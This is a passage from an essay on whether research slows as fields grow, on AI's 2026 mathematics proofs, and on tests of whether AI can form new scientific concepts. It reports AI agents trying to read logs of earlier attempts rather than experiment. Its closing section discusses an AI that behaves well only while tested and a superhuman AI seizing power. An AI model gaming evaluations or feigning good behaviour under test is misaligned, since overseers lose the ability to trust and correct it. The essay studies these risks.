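Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that steady doubling is an odd standard for judging researchers. Chips had become tens of millions of times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling was a far larger step than the first. That is a fair point about the word "harder", but the chip industry still used many more researchers to keep the rate of improvement constant. The industry also knew exactly what it was trying to improve, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people it takes to find a new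 concept.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) looked more directly at whether new ideas replace old ones. It used data on 90 million papers in 241 subjects to compare each subject's fifty most-cited papers from one year to the next. When a subject published 1,000 papers a year, the rankings for consecutive years had a correlation of 0.25, where 1 means an identical order. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74.

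Chance probably explains some of this. Random variation alone will reorder the top papers if they get only a few dozen citations a year, and it has less effect when they get thousands. But chance doesn't explain why, in the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept their yearly citation counts while papers just outside the top 1 percent got about 17 percent fewer citations each year.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge new ones by how they relate to famous old ones, so authors write with the famous ones in mind. New ideas also compete for attention, and few get enough to spread. Papers that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1 percent took a median of nine years to do so in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. In large fields, papers seem to succeed almost immediately or not at all, which would be bad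 for an idea that takes time to gain readers, as Mendel's did. Chu and Evans can't rule out other explanations, though the effect of field size remained after they allowed for the passage of time.

It's unclear whether alignment counts as a small field or as part of a large one. Artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects in their data, and much alignment work competes with other AI research for attention.

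The most famous and most disputed evidence that science is slowing down comes from Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive. They used the same kind of disruption index that Cui and his co-authors used to study ageing scientists. *Below the Surface* (2026) puts the fall at around 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and 80 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

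Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the original charts of score distributions. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers listed without references in a similar database and found that 93 had some. Such errors became rarer as records improved, which would lower the average score even if science had not changed.

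Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' database was worse than their own. It included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, none of which one would expect to cite anything. The database behind the original result contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, and had the references right for 45 of them. When Park and colleagues left out every paper without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. The index probably did decline, but the size of the decline depends heavily on which records one includes.

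*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, and the team found the studies by searching for work that cited four papers, including two that Funk had co-written, so the selection isn't neutral. The list does include studies that use the text of patents instead of citations, as well as some exceptions to the decline. One study found AI research becoming more disruptive after 2014, although another found AI patents becoming less disruptive.

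The most relevant study on the list, from 2025, found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If the score does measure breaks with past work, science has added a great many researchers without getting more major breaks each year. That would be worse than the diminishing returns in the chip industry.

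But the doubts that Larrègue and Gingras raised about the index also apply to Chu and Evans's finding that larger fields have a lower share of disruptive papers, though not to their findings about the most-cited papers. Larrègue and Gingras also found that the ten countries with the highest shares of disruptive papers averaged about 2,600 authors, while the ten with the lowest shares averaged about 40,000. Scientists in small countries work in the same worldwide fields as everyone else, so field size can't explain their high scores.

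In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported that small teams tend to disrupt existing work while large teams tend to develop it. This fits the history of quantum mechanics, which a few people completed alone or in small groups. But large teams may take on different kinds of problems, so splitting up a large team might not make its members more original.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much their field should grow. Some say that slow progress is to be expected from a few hundred people, and that the problem needs tens of thousands. Others reply that thousands of newcomers would settle into existing research programmes and compete on whatever is easiest to measure. The evidence on large fields partly supports the second group, because a new idea can get less attention when more papers are published. The N-path calculation supports growth only if the newcomers try different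 things, and it suggests that the first hundred independent attempts matter far more than the next nine hundred.

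## Has AI shortened the time it takes to settle an open problem?

AI companies can now run thousands of AI agents on one problem, while few universities could pay for a hundred independent attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours.

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest test so far of whether AI shortens research, because we know when people posed the main problems, and a computer can check the solutions. AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to find and check a proof, but it has done much less to speed up the slower work of understanding proofs and building on them.

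### What AI solved in 2026

The first famous problem that AI settled was the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős thought that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n, however the points are arranged. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that most mathematicians believed him until 20 May, when OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had found a counterexample.

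The September problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If all 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours, they put in about 100 years of agent time, so running them in parallel saved a great deal of time.

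The 88 hours do not include earlier human work on the problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had nearly finished related proofs with AI help. Tao (2026) explains that they extended an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The approach is to start with a flow and repeatedly add small ripples, which the larger flow amplifies until they take over. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports Buckmaster's view that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, blow-up without an outside force, though their readable proof was still incomplete.

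OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and had a computer-checkable version the next day.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that the points where a particular function, the zeta function, equals zero all lie on one straight line, apart from a simple family he already understood. If he was right, the number of primes up to x never differs from a known formula by much more than √x. His guess, the Riemann hypothesis, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,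 checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, lists three more results from the summer, which the table includes.

| Problem | Posed | Settled in 2026 | Years open | Machine time, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | 80 | |
| Jacobian conjecture, for three or more variables | 1939 | July | 87 | |
| Whether every group is "sofic" | late 1990s | August | about 30 | |
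| Whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | 1940s | August | about 80 | |
| Navier–Stokes | 2000, as a prize problem | September | 26 | 88 hours, about 10,000 agents |
| Local smoothing | 1991 | October | 35 | |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | 167 | months of work with Claude |

Hardly anyone expected this. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams adds that a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, saw only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

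### How much faster is that?

We can't infer from a list of famous successes how much faster mathematics has become, because the list leaves out the problems that AI failed to solve. Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that companies usually announce only their successes and often don't disclose how many attempts they made.

OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful because we know roughly how many problems the model tried. It contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Yang-Hui He says mathematicians generally agree that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims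 that are wrong.

The 372 problems are about 9 percent of the 4,000. The half-life of 117 years, which AI Impacts estimated from famous conjectures, gives the time that mathematicians would once have needed to settle the same share of a set:

t = 117 × log₂(1/0.91) ≈ 16 years.

This comparison is loose because progress on a problem is not always a solution. If only half of the 372 are full solutions, the figure falls to about 8 years. The problems were also probably easier on average than the famous conjectures behind the half-life. Settling 9 percent would take about 7 years at the rough half-life of 55 years for Erdős's problems, which is still much longer than it takes to run one prompt per problem.

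A model that tries every problem on a list solves the ones it can, and the rest may need a better model or a different method. The first 9 percent is therefore not a reason to expect another 9 percent every few months.

Another set of problems avoids some of these difficulties. In May, Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, brought together 500 mathematicians and physicists to write open problems for its FrontierMath benchmark, and proposers and referees graded each problem's importance in advance. By autumn, AI working alone had solved five of the 49 accepted problems, and people working with AI had solved another five. At the old half-life, solving ten of 49 would take nearly 40 years. However, six of the ten had the lowest of the four grades, "moderately interesting", and the proposers may have chosen problems they thought were within reach.

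Success rates also seem to be rising quickly. In January a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 of Erdős's problems. It solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The success rate rose from 0.6 percent to 2.5 percent in four months, though the second team tried only problems already written in formal logic.

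### From a proof to an accepted theory

Tao divides solving a mathematical problem into five stages, in which mathematicians find a proof, verify it, explain it, get it published and accepted, and finally work it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. He says AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages in many cases. He considers the last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest to speed up with AI.

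The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how fast verification can now be. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof. Alpöge released his as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors the next day. AI can also help check proofs that people write. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had not used AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

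A successful computer check verifies only the version of the proof written in code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds, but readers of the written proof can't assume that a computer has checked it.

Explaining proofs has sped up less. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about fluids without friction came first and the Riemann hypothesis came last. Alpöge had released no readable account of the Riemann proof, and the written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore,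 2026).

Mathematicians are working on a shorter account, often with AI. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but doesn't prove the key estimate. AI is helping with the explanation too, but these accounts still leave out the hardest part of the argument.

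Tao has mixed feelings about AI's mathematical writing. It often explains trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. He also worries that it can be too smooth, without the signs of struggle that people tend to leave when they write up a proof. Those signs, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, show readers where to slow down.

Publication depends on volunteers who review papers, and AI has given them more to review. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five submissions and require a video for each paper, in which an author explains the work. Tao suggests a similar test, that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they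 can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Even with the five-paper limit, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for earlier conferences.

New proofs can also arrive before mathematicians have absorbed the last ones. On 20 October, Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invited people to use AI to explore arguments that rule out Siegel zeros, which are possible exceptions to a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. He wanted AI to improve human understanding of mathematics instead of replacing it. A month later, Alpöge's proof, which covers the general version, ruled out all such exceptions. The earlier arguments may still be worth learning from, but mathematicians now also have a far longer proof to digest.

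Other scientists report similar bottlenecks. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Although these are self-reports, the longer backlogs suggest that testing now holds up more of the work. They don't show that research has slowed down, since a laboratory can test more hypotheses than before and still fall behind if its scientists think of new ones even faster.

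The half-life of a conjecture covers only the part of the work that AI has accelerated most. A conceptual revolution also has to gain acceptance, which took a median of ten years in the historical cases.

### Do the proofs contain new concepts?

The philosopher Yehuda Rav argued in 1999 that a theorem is only a summary of what mathematicians get from its proof. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Proofs contain methods, constructions and conceptual distinctions that people can use on other problems. If nobody can follow a proof, it settles the question but people miss most of that benefit.

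The unit distance result has done best by this standard. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. A companion paper by nine mathematicians includes a streamlined human version of the proof, and in it Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the result to a top journal "without any hesitation". Within days, researchers were using related techniques to solve other important problems. Four mathematicians, for example, disproved one version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which says that if you take pairs of numbers from a set and either add or multiply them, at least one of the two operations must give a great many different answers. But the method's basic concepts were already familiar to number theorists, and the new step was applying them to a problem about points on a plane.

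Opinion on the Riemann proof is less settled. Tao said in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" for such a problem, or a new connection found between existing areas. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required new mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

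*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* gives some support to Zador's first point. The proof puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, then shows that a zero in the wrong place would break that limit. The hard part is proving the limit, which takes several established tools, including a chain of about √x "theta lifts", a standard operation in number theory. Using so many in a row may be a new idea, and a proof that draws on so many areas could easily contain the kind of connection Tao had in mind. Two number theorists interviewed by Scientific American discussed what its ideas could lead to. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to know, which seems the safest view two weeks after its release.

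Tao (2026) was more worried about Navier–Stokes, and warned on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters have little need for the answer because their methods already work well, so much of the problem's value lay in what mathematicians would learn by solving it. They may still learn a good deal, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had been reworking their related proofs so that people could follow them.

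None of the 2026 results is yet a conceptual revolution in the sense used here, because they all answer questions already stated in existing concepts. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues proposed a harder standard, the Birch Test, which requires an AI to find a new conjecture without human guidance. The conjecture must be precise, and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He says no major conjecture has passed. The closest candidate may be a pattern in elliptic curves that he and three co-authors found with machine learning. Number theorists are still studying it, but people guided the discovery. Some of his colleagues think AI will never be creative enough to open new fields. Yang-Hui He is neutral, since solving open problems already takes a good deal of creativity.

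## Can AI produce new concepts?

The proofs of 2026 answered questions people had already stated, so we can't tell from them whether AI could have come up with something like Einstein's concept of time. One way to find out is to train a language model only on text from before a scientific revolution, show it the anomalies scientists faced, and see whether it finds the new theory.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of this test in February 2026. He would train a model on text only up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an Einstein-style breakthrough?"; Zhang [张], 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on several teams that have since tried something similar. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, so a model trained on his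 papers would only need to turn that idea into a usable theory. A cut-off of 1906 would also test whether the model could find the idea.

David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a detailed protocol called the Einstein Test in May 2026. A committee picks a past breakthrough and gives the AI everything people knew beforehand. The committee also describes the problems scientists were then trying to solve, but tries not to point out clues that look important only in hindsight. The AI can ask for experiments, and human assistants supply the results if scientists of the time could have obtained them. The AI passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better.

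The list of problems is probably the hardest part to make fair. Astronomers once couldn't fully explain the motions of the Moon, Uranus and Mercury, and only Mercury's required a new theory of gravity. An AI told only about Mercury doesn't have to work out which puzzle matters, a step that can take scientists decades.

### Why the strongest models can't take the test

The best current models were trained on text about relativity, so they could pass a test of rediscovering it by recalling the theory. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove its knowledge of what came after.

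Disguising the problem also creates difficulties. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the evidence. The experiment used three historical pairs, including Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and two invented pairs. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time when it saw the usual names, but only 48 percent when the researchers replaced every name. Guessing would score 50 percent. Even with the names replaced, the model picked relativity every time because it could recognise the algebra.

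Without relativity, the score on the disguised pairs would have been about 35 percent. The score on the invented pairs fell from 83 to 25 percent. The model presumably hadn't read about those pairs, so removing the names may also have removed meaning that helped it. A low score on a disguised problem is therefore hard to interpret. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, also restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, and would face both difficulties.

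### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of pre-1900 text. He then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light below a certain frequency knocks no electrons out of a metal, however bright the light is.

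Zhang reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model mostly failed, producing phrases that sounded like physics but showed little grasp of how the observations were related.

The answer about pulses is less impressive than it looks. Nineteenth-century books discussed Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the general idea was available. A reader who knows the right answer can also pick one good line out of many bad ones, which a physicist in 1900 could not have done. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version of the model, gives its score on Hla's physics evaluation as 0.58 and mentions a later version that did better. But whoever designs the training rewards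 already knows how the physics turned out, so an improved score may partly reflect hindsight.

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger model, Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, and trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) raises Hassabis's question but reports other tests. In one, Talkie was given a few Python programs and asked to write new ones, although its training text came from before digital computers. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

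They also suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, and give Turing's 1936 paper on computability as an example. Computability would be a good choice, because by 1928 Hilbert had asked the question that Turing answered, and mathematicians can check an answer. But Turing relied on techniques that Gödel published in 1931, just after Talkie's cut-off, so Talkie would have to invent those too.

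### How later text leaks in

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Libraries misdate some books, and editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Modern software for reading scanned pages can insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues used older software that makes many more spelling errors. Talkie can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that Hla's standard model was also trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a stricter version trained without it.

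Modern models can add knowledge at a later stage of training. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing talkie* that Talkie's developers used Anthropic's Claude models to turn it into a chatbot. Claude judged its answers and held practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website.

Leaks of later knowledge into training data matter because even a sentence or two can reveal a new concept. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a very small model (110 million parameters) on general books from which he had tried to remove all modern astronomy. He then created a second version by training the model further on astronomy from before Copernicus. Both versions sometimes wrote that the Earth moves, though about 94 percent of their output was only partly coherent.

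De Bernardis suggests that, if his filter worked, the models recombined patterns from the remaining text. But the version that wasn't trained on the old astronomy mentioned a moving Earth in 8.3 percent of its answers, compared with 5.7 percent for the version that was. This seems more consistent with text about a moving Earth getting past the filter, because the general books included fairly recent ones. If the model had derived the idea from Ptolemy's account of the planets, training on Ptolemy would probably have made it more common.

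### What a failure would tell us

A failure by one of these models is only weak evidence about what the strongest models can do. By a common estimate, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token. That gives about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for the initial training of Hla's model and 2 × 10²² for Talkie. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed about 3 × 10²³, roughly fifteen times as many as Talkie, and it couldn't reliably multiply large numbers. Nobody would have expected GPT-3 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is not surprising when a smaller model fails to discover relativity.

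Scanned old text is also poor training material. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple corrections raised this to 70 percent. Hla's model and Talkie both learned mainly from English text, although much of the physics leading to relativity and quantum theory appeared in German.

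Larger models are possible, but the supply of historical text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A strict test of a model as capable as today's best would therefore require a way for the model to learn much more from the same text. Hla has at least made the test fairer by extending his cut-off. *GPT-1905* describes his model, which knows of Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory, but not special relativity.

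### Experiments in invented worlds

Another way to prevent a model from remembering the answer is to test it on invented laws. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) places an AI agent in simulated worlds whose laws differ slightly from ours. In one world, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude Code, gets a table of observations with neutral labels and can analyse them with Python.

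A scientist who knows physics should need strong evidence before accepting an unfamiliar law. In terms of probability,

log [P(new | data) / P(old | data)] = log [P(data | new) / P(data | old)] + log [P(new) / P(old)].

If the agent initially considers the familiar law a thousand times more likely than the new one, it will favor the new law only if the data are more than a thousand times more probable under it. Chauhan scored separately whether each proposed law predicted new observations and whether it was the true one.

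| Altered world | Familiar law | True law | Predicted well | Found the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | power of 2 | power of 2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | power of 1 | power of 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | power of 1 | power of 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | ordinary pendulum | extra term for large swings | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two other worlds | | | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All | | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

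Chauhan's study is unfinished, with 23 of 60 planned runs attempted. Only two of the completed runs used unaltered laws. The agent succeeded in both, but two runs are too few to show that its existing beliefs caused its failures in the runs with altered laws. The data in some worlds may also have been too poor to distinguish the laws.

Two runs are more informative than the totals. In a gravity run, the agent noticed that the orbit slowly turned, which it would not do under an exact inverse-square law, and used this to estimate the power at about 2.3. In a drag run, the agent chose the familiar power of 1 because it was simpler, even though its own analysis favoured a power of about 1.54. So the agent can abandon a well-known law, but it doesn't always do so when its own analysis gives it reason to.

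Finding a new exponent for a force law is still not a conceptual revolution. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury's orbit by making the exponent in Newton's law of gravity very slightly larger than 2. Chauhan's gravity world rewards that kind of answer, but explaining the orbit required physicists to stop treating gravity as a force in flat space.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British government research funding agency ARIA, describes a more open-ended experiment. ARIA invented five worlds with about five unfamiliar rules each, and let AI agents design their own experiments for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two of the chemistry rules, but it found every relationship in a world designed to test causal reasoning. Neither model found more than three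 of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

These scores are generous, because ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalize wrong rules. But they had risen sharply over the previous six months, so they are probably out of date. Some agents had tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of experimenting, and ARIA had to prevent this.

### Does AI only work within existing frameworks?

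*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI in physics has been moving away from theory. People first learned to predict eclipses from repeating patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later found principles that explain the laws. Early discovery programs looked for formulas in data, but many of the most successful recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without giving an explicit theory.

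Shalyt and colleagues list new solutions and new equations discovered by AI, but put only a question mark under new mathematical frameworks. They think systems like AlphaFold are badly suited to finding such a framework. An observation may contradict one of a theory's explicit concepts and cause a crisis, but if a prediction system with no explicit concepts makes mistakes, its developers can only retrain it.

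Zhang describes an experiment that illustrates the worry. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity, and tested whether it had found that law. The model had learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a theory, but weaker evidence that AI can't produce one. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to what people have chosen to build. A language model can write down a theory and revise it, as the agents in the invented worlds did. Shalyt and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might invent mathematics they can't explain to people, in which case insisting on explanations might slow progress. But researchers can't use concepts they don't understand, so such a discovery wouldn't lead to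 a working consensus.

Zahavy goes further and argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the step Einstein took to reach general relativity. He calls this step abduction, which means inventing an explanation for something puzzling. He distinguishes it from deduction, which works out what follows from a rule, and induction, which infers a rule from many examples. He thinks a modern model could have derived the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions, because there was so little data to learn them from.

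Zahavy is right that nobody could have found general relativity by fitting curves to data, but that doesn't show that language models can only fit curves. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (Aguilar and Aguirre, 2025) offers a possible alternative. It describes a new concept as something that satisfies a set of constraints, such as keeping the speed of light constant, and reconstructs Einstein's path to the relativity of time as formal steps that a program can search for. Aguilar and Aguirre chose the steps knowing where they led, so this isn't a rediscovery. But it suggests that an ordinary search could reach a new concept if someone knows which assumptions to keep and which to give up.

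Nearly every physicist of 1904 would have failed the Einstein Test too. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Michelson and many others responded to his experiment by assuming that something hid the ether's effects. If an AI failed the test, that would therefore be weak evidence that it can't do useful conceptual work.

AI may have come closest to producing its own concept when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. He adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. People had also supplied the question. Jedlička (2026) finds in *Quo Vadis?* that people working with the most autonomous research systems can be left with only setting the objective, writing the prompt and supervising.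 A new concept often matters most in setting the objective.

### Can anyone check a new concept quickly?

AI has done much better at solving problems that people had already stated, such as the ones it solved in mathematics in 2026, than at producing new concepts. A common explanation is how developers train the models. A model tries a problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. This works well for calculations, code and formal proofs, because a program can mark millions of answers quickly. If a model proposes a new way to think about time, there may be nothing to mark it against.

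Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show why marking matters so much. A discovery is a true statement that wasn't in the training data, so a model can make one only by producing statements it has never seen, some of which will be false. If γ is the chance that one of its plausible new statements is true, then

discoveries / false statements = γ / (1 − γ).

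At γ = 0.5, the model makes one discovery for each mistake, and at γ = 0.01 it makes one for every 99 mistakes. The wider theory was tested on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, not new concepts, but the arithmetic applies to any kind of guess. Ninety-nine wrong formulas matter little if a computer can reject them, but 99 wrong theories could take a field years to rule out.

Some of the historical concepts passed a quick test, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit. But Copernicus's predictions were hardly better than Ptolemy's, and special relativity gave the same equations for the electron as Lorentz's theory. A program that scored theories only by their predictions would have given Copernicus's and Einstein's theories little or no advantage over these rivals, and in 1906 it would have lowered the score of Einstein's theory because of Kaufmann's measurements.

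Mullainathan proposes judging an AI's theories by their simplicity and how much they explain, as well as by their predictions. That would have helped Copernicus and Einstein. But the agent in Chauhan's drag world chose the wrong law because it was simpler, so developers would still have to decide how much weight to give simplicity.

Researchers could also test a concept by using it. They could give a proposed definition to hundreds of AI agents and measure whether the agents solve more open problems with it than without it. In mathematics this might take days, whereas people once needed years to find out whether a definition was fruitful. It would be much slower in a field like geology, where using a concept means collecting new data.

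Even in mathematics, a proof can't show that a definition captures what people meant by the term. A computer could have verified every proof based on Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 definition of secure encryption without revealing that the definition left out attackers who send altered messages.

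## Does alignment need new concepts, and could AI supply them?

If alignment researchers had to define a trustworthy AI before they could build one, they would run the same risk as Goldwasser and Micali. But if alignment doesn't need a conceptual revolution, the 40-year median for such revolutions is irrelevant to it. Engineers made air travel very safe mostly by finding and fixing faults one at a time, using physics they already knew, and some alignment researchers expect to make AI safe in much the same way.

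### No second chances

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this can't work for AI that is far more capable than people. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that scientists usually agree on a false theory first and give it up only when the evidence forces them to, as astronomers did with the stationary Earth. With such an AI, the evidence against a false theory of alignment would be that the AI killed everyone. They think humanity could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. But if researchers could never test their ideas on a much smarter AI, Yudkowsky and Soares expect they would settle on a wrong answer even after three hundred years.

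*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), makes a similar argument with the ether as its example. It says that nineteenth-century physicists believed in the ether without supporting evidence until experiments and Einstein's theory corrected them. This is a little unfair, since Fizeau's experiment with running water had seemed to confirm a detailed prediction about the ether. Fizeau's result makes the example more worrying for alignment, because researchers could have good evidence for a theory and still be wrong.

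History supports Yudkowsky and Soares only in part. Geologists and ulcer specialists needed new evidence to change their minds, but researchers in some other fields corrected their errors by reasoning. Cryptographers closed the gap in Goldwasser and Micali's definition about seven years before Bleichenbacher's attack. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity mainly because it clashed with special relativity. So researchers can sometimes find an error before it does harm, especially in mathematical work.

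In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test what a superhuman AI would do if it had a real chance to seize power, but argues that people often make good predictions about situations they haven't tested. He can be confident that Bob won't stab him with a butcher knife without first handing Bob one. An AI would be harder to predict than Bob, who probably isn't behaving well just to get the knife. It might recognise a test and behave well only until the test is over, which Carlsmith accepts is a crucial problem.

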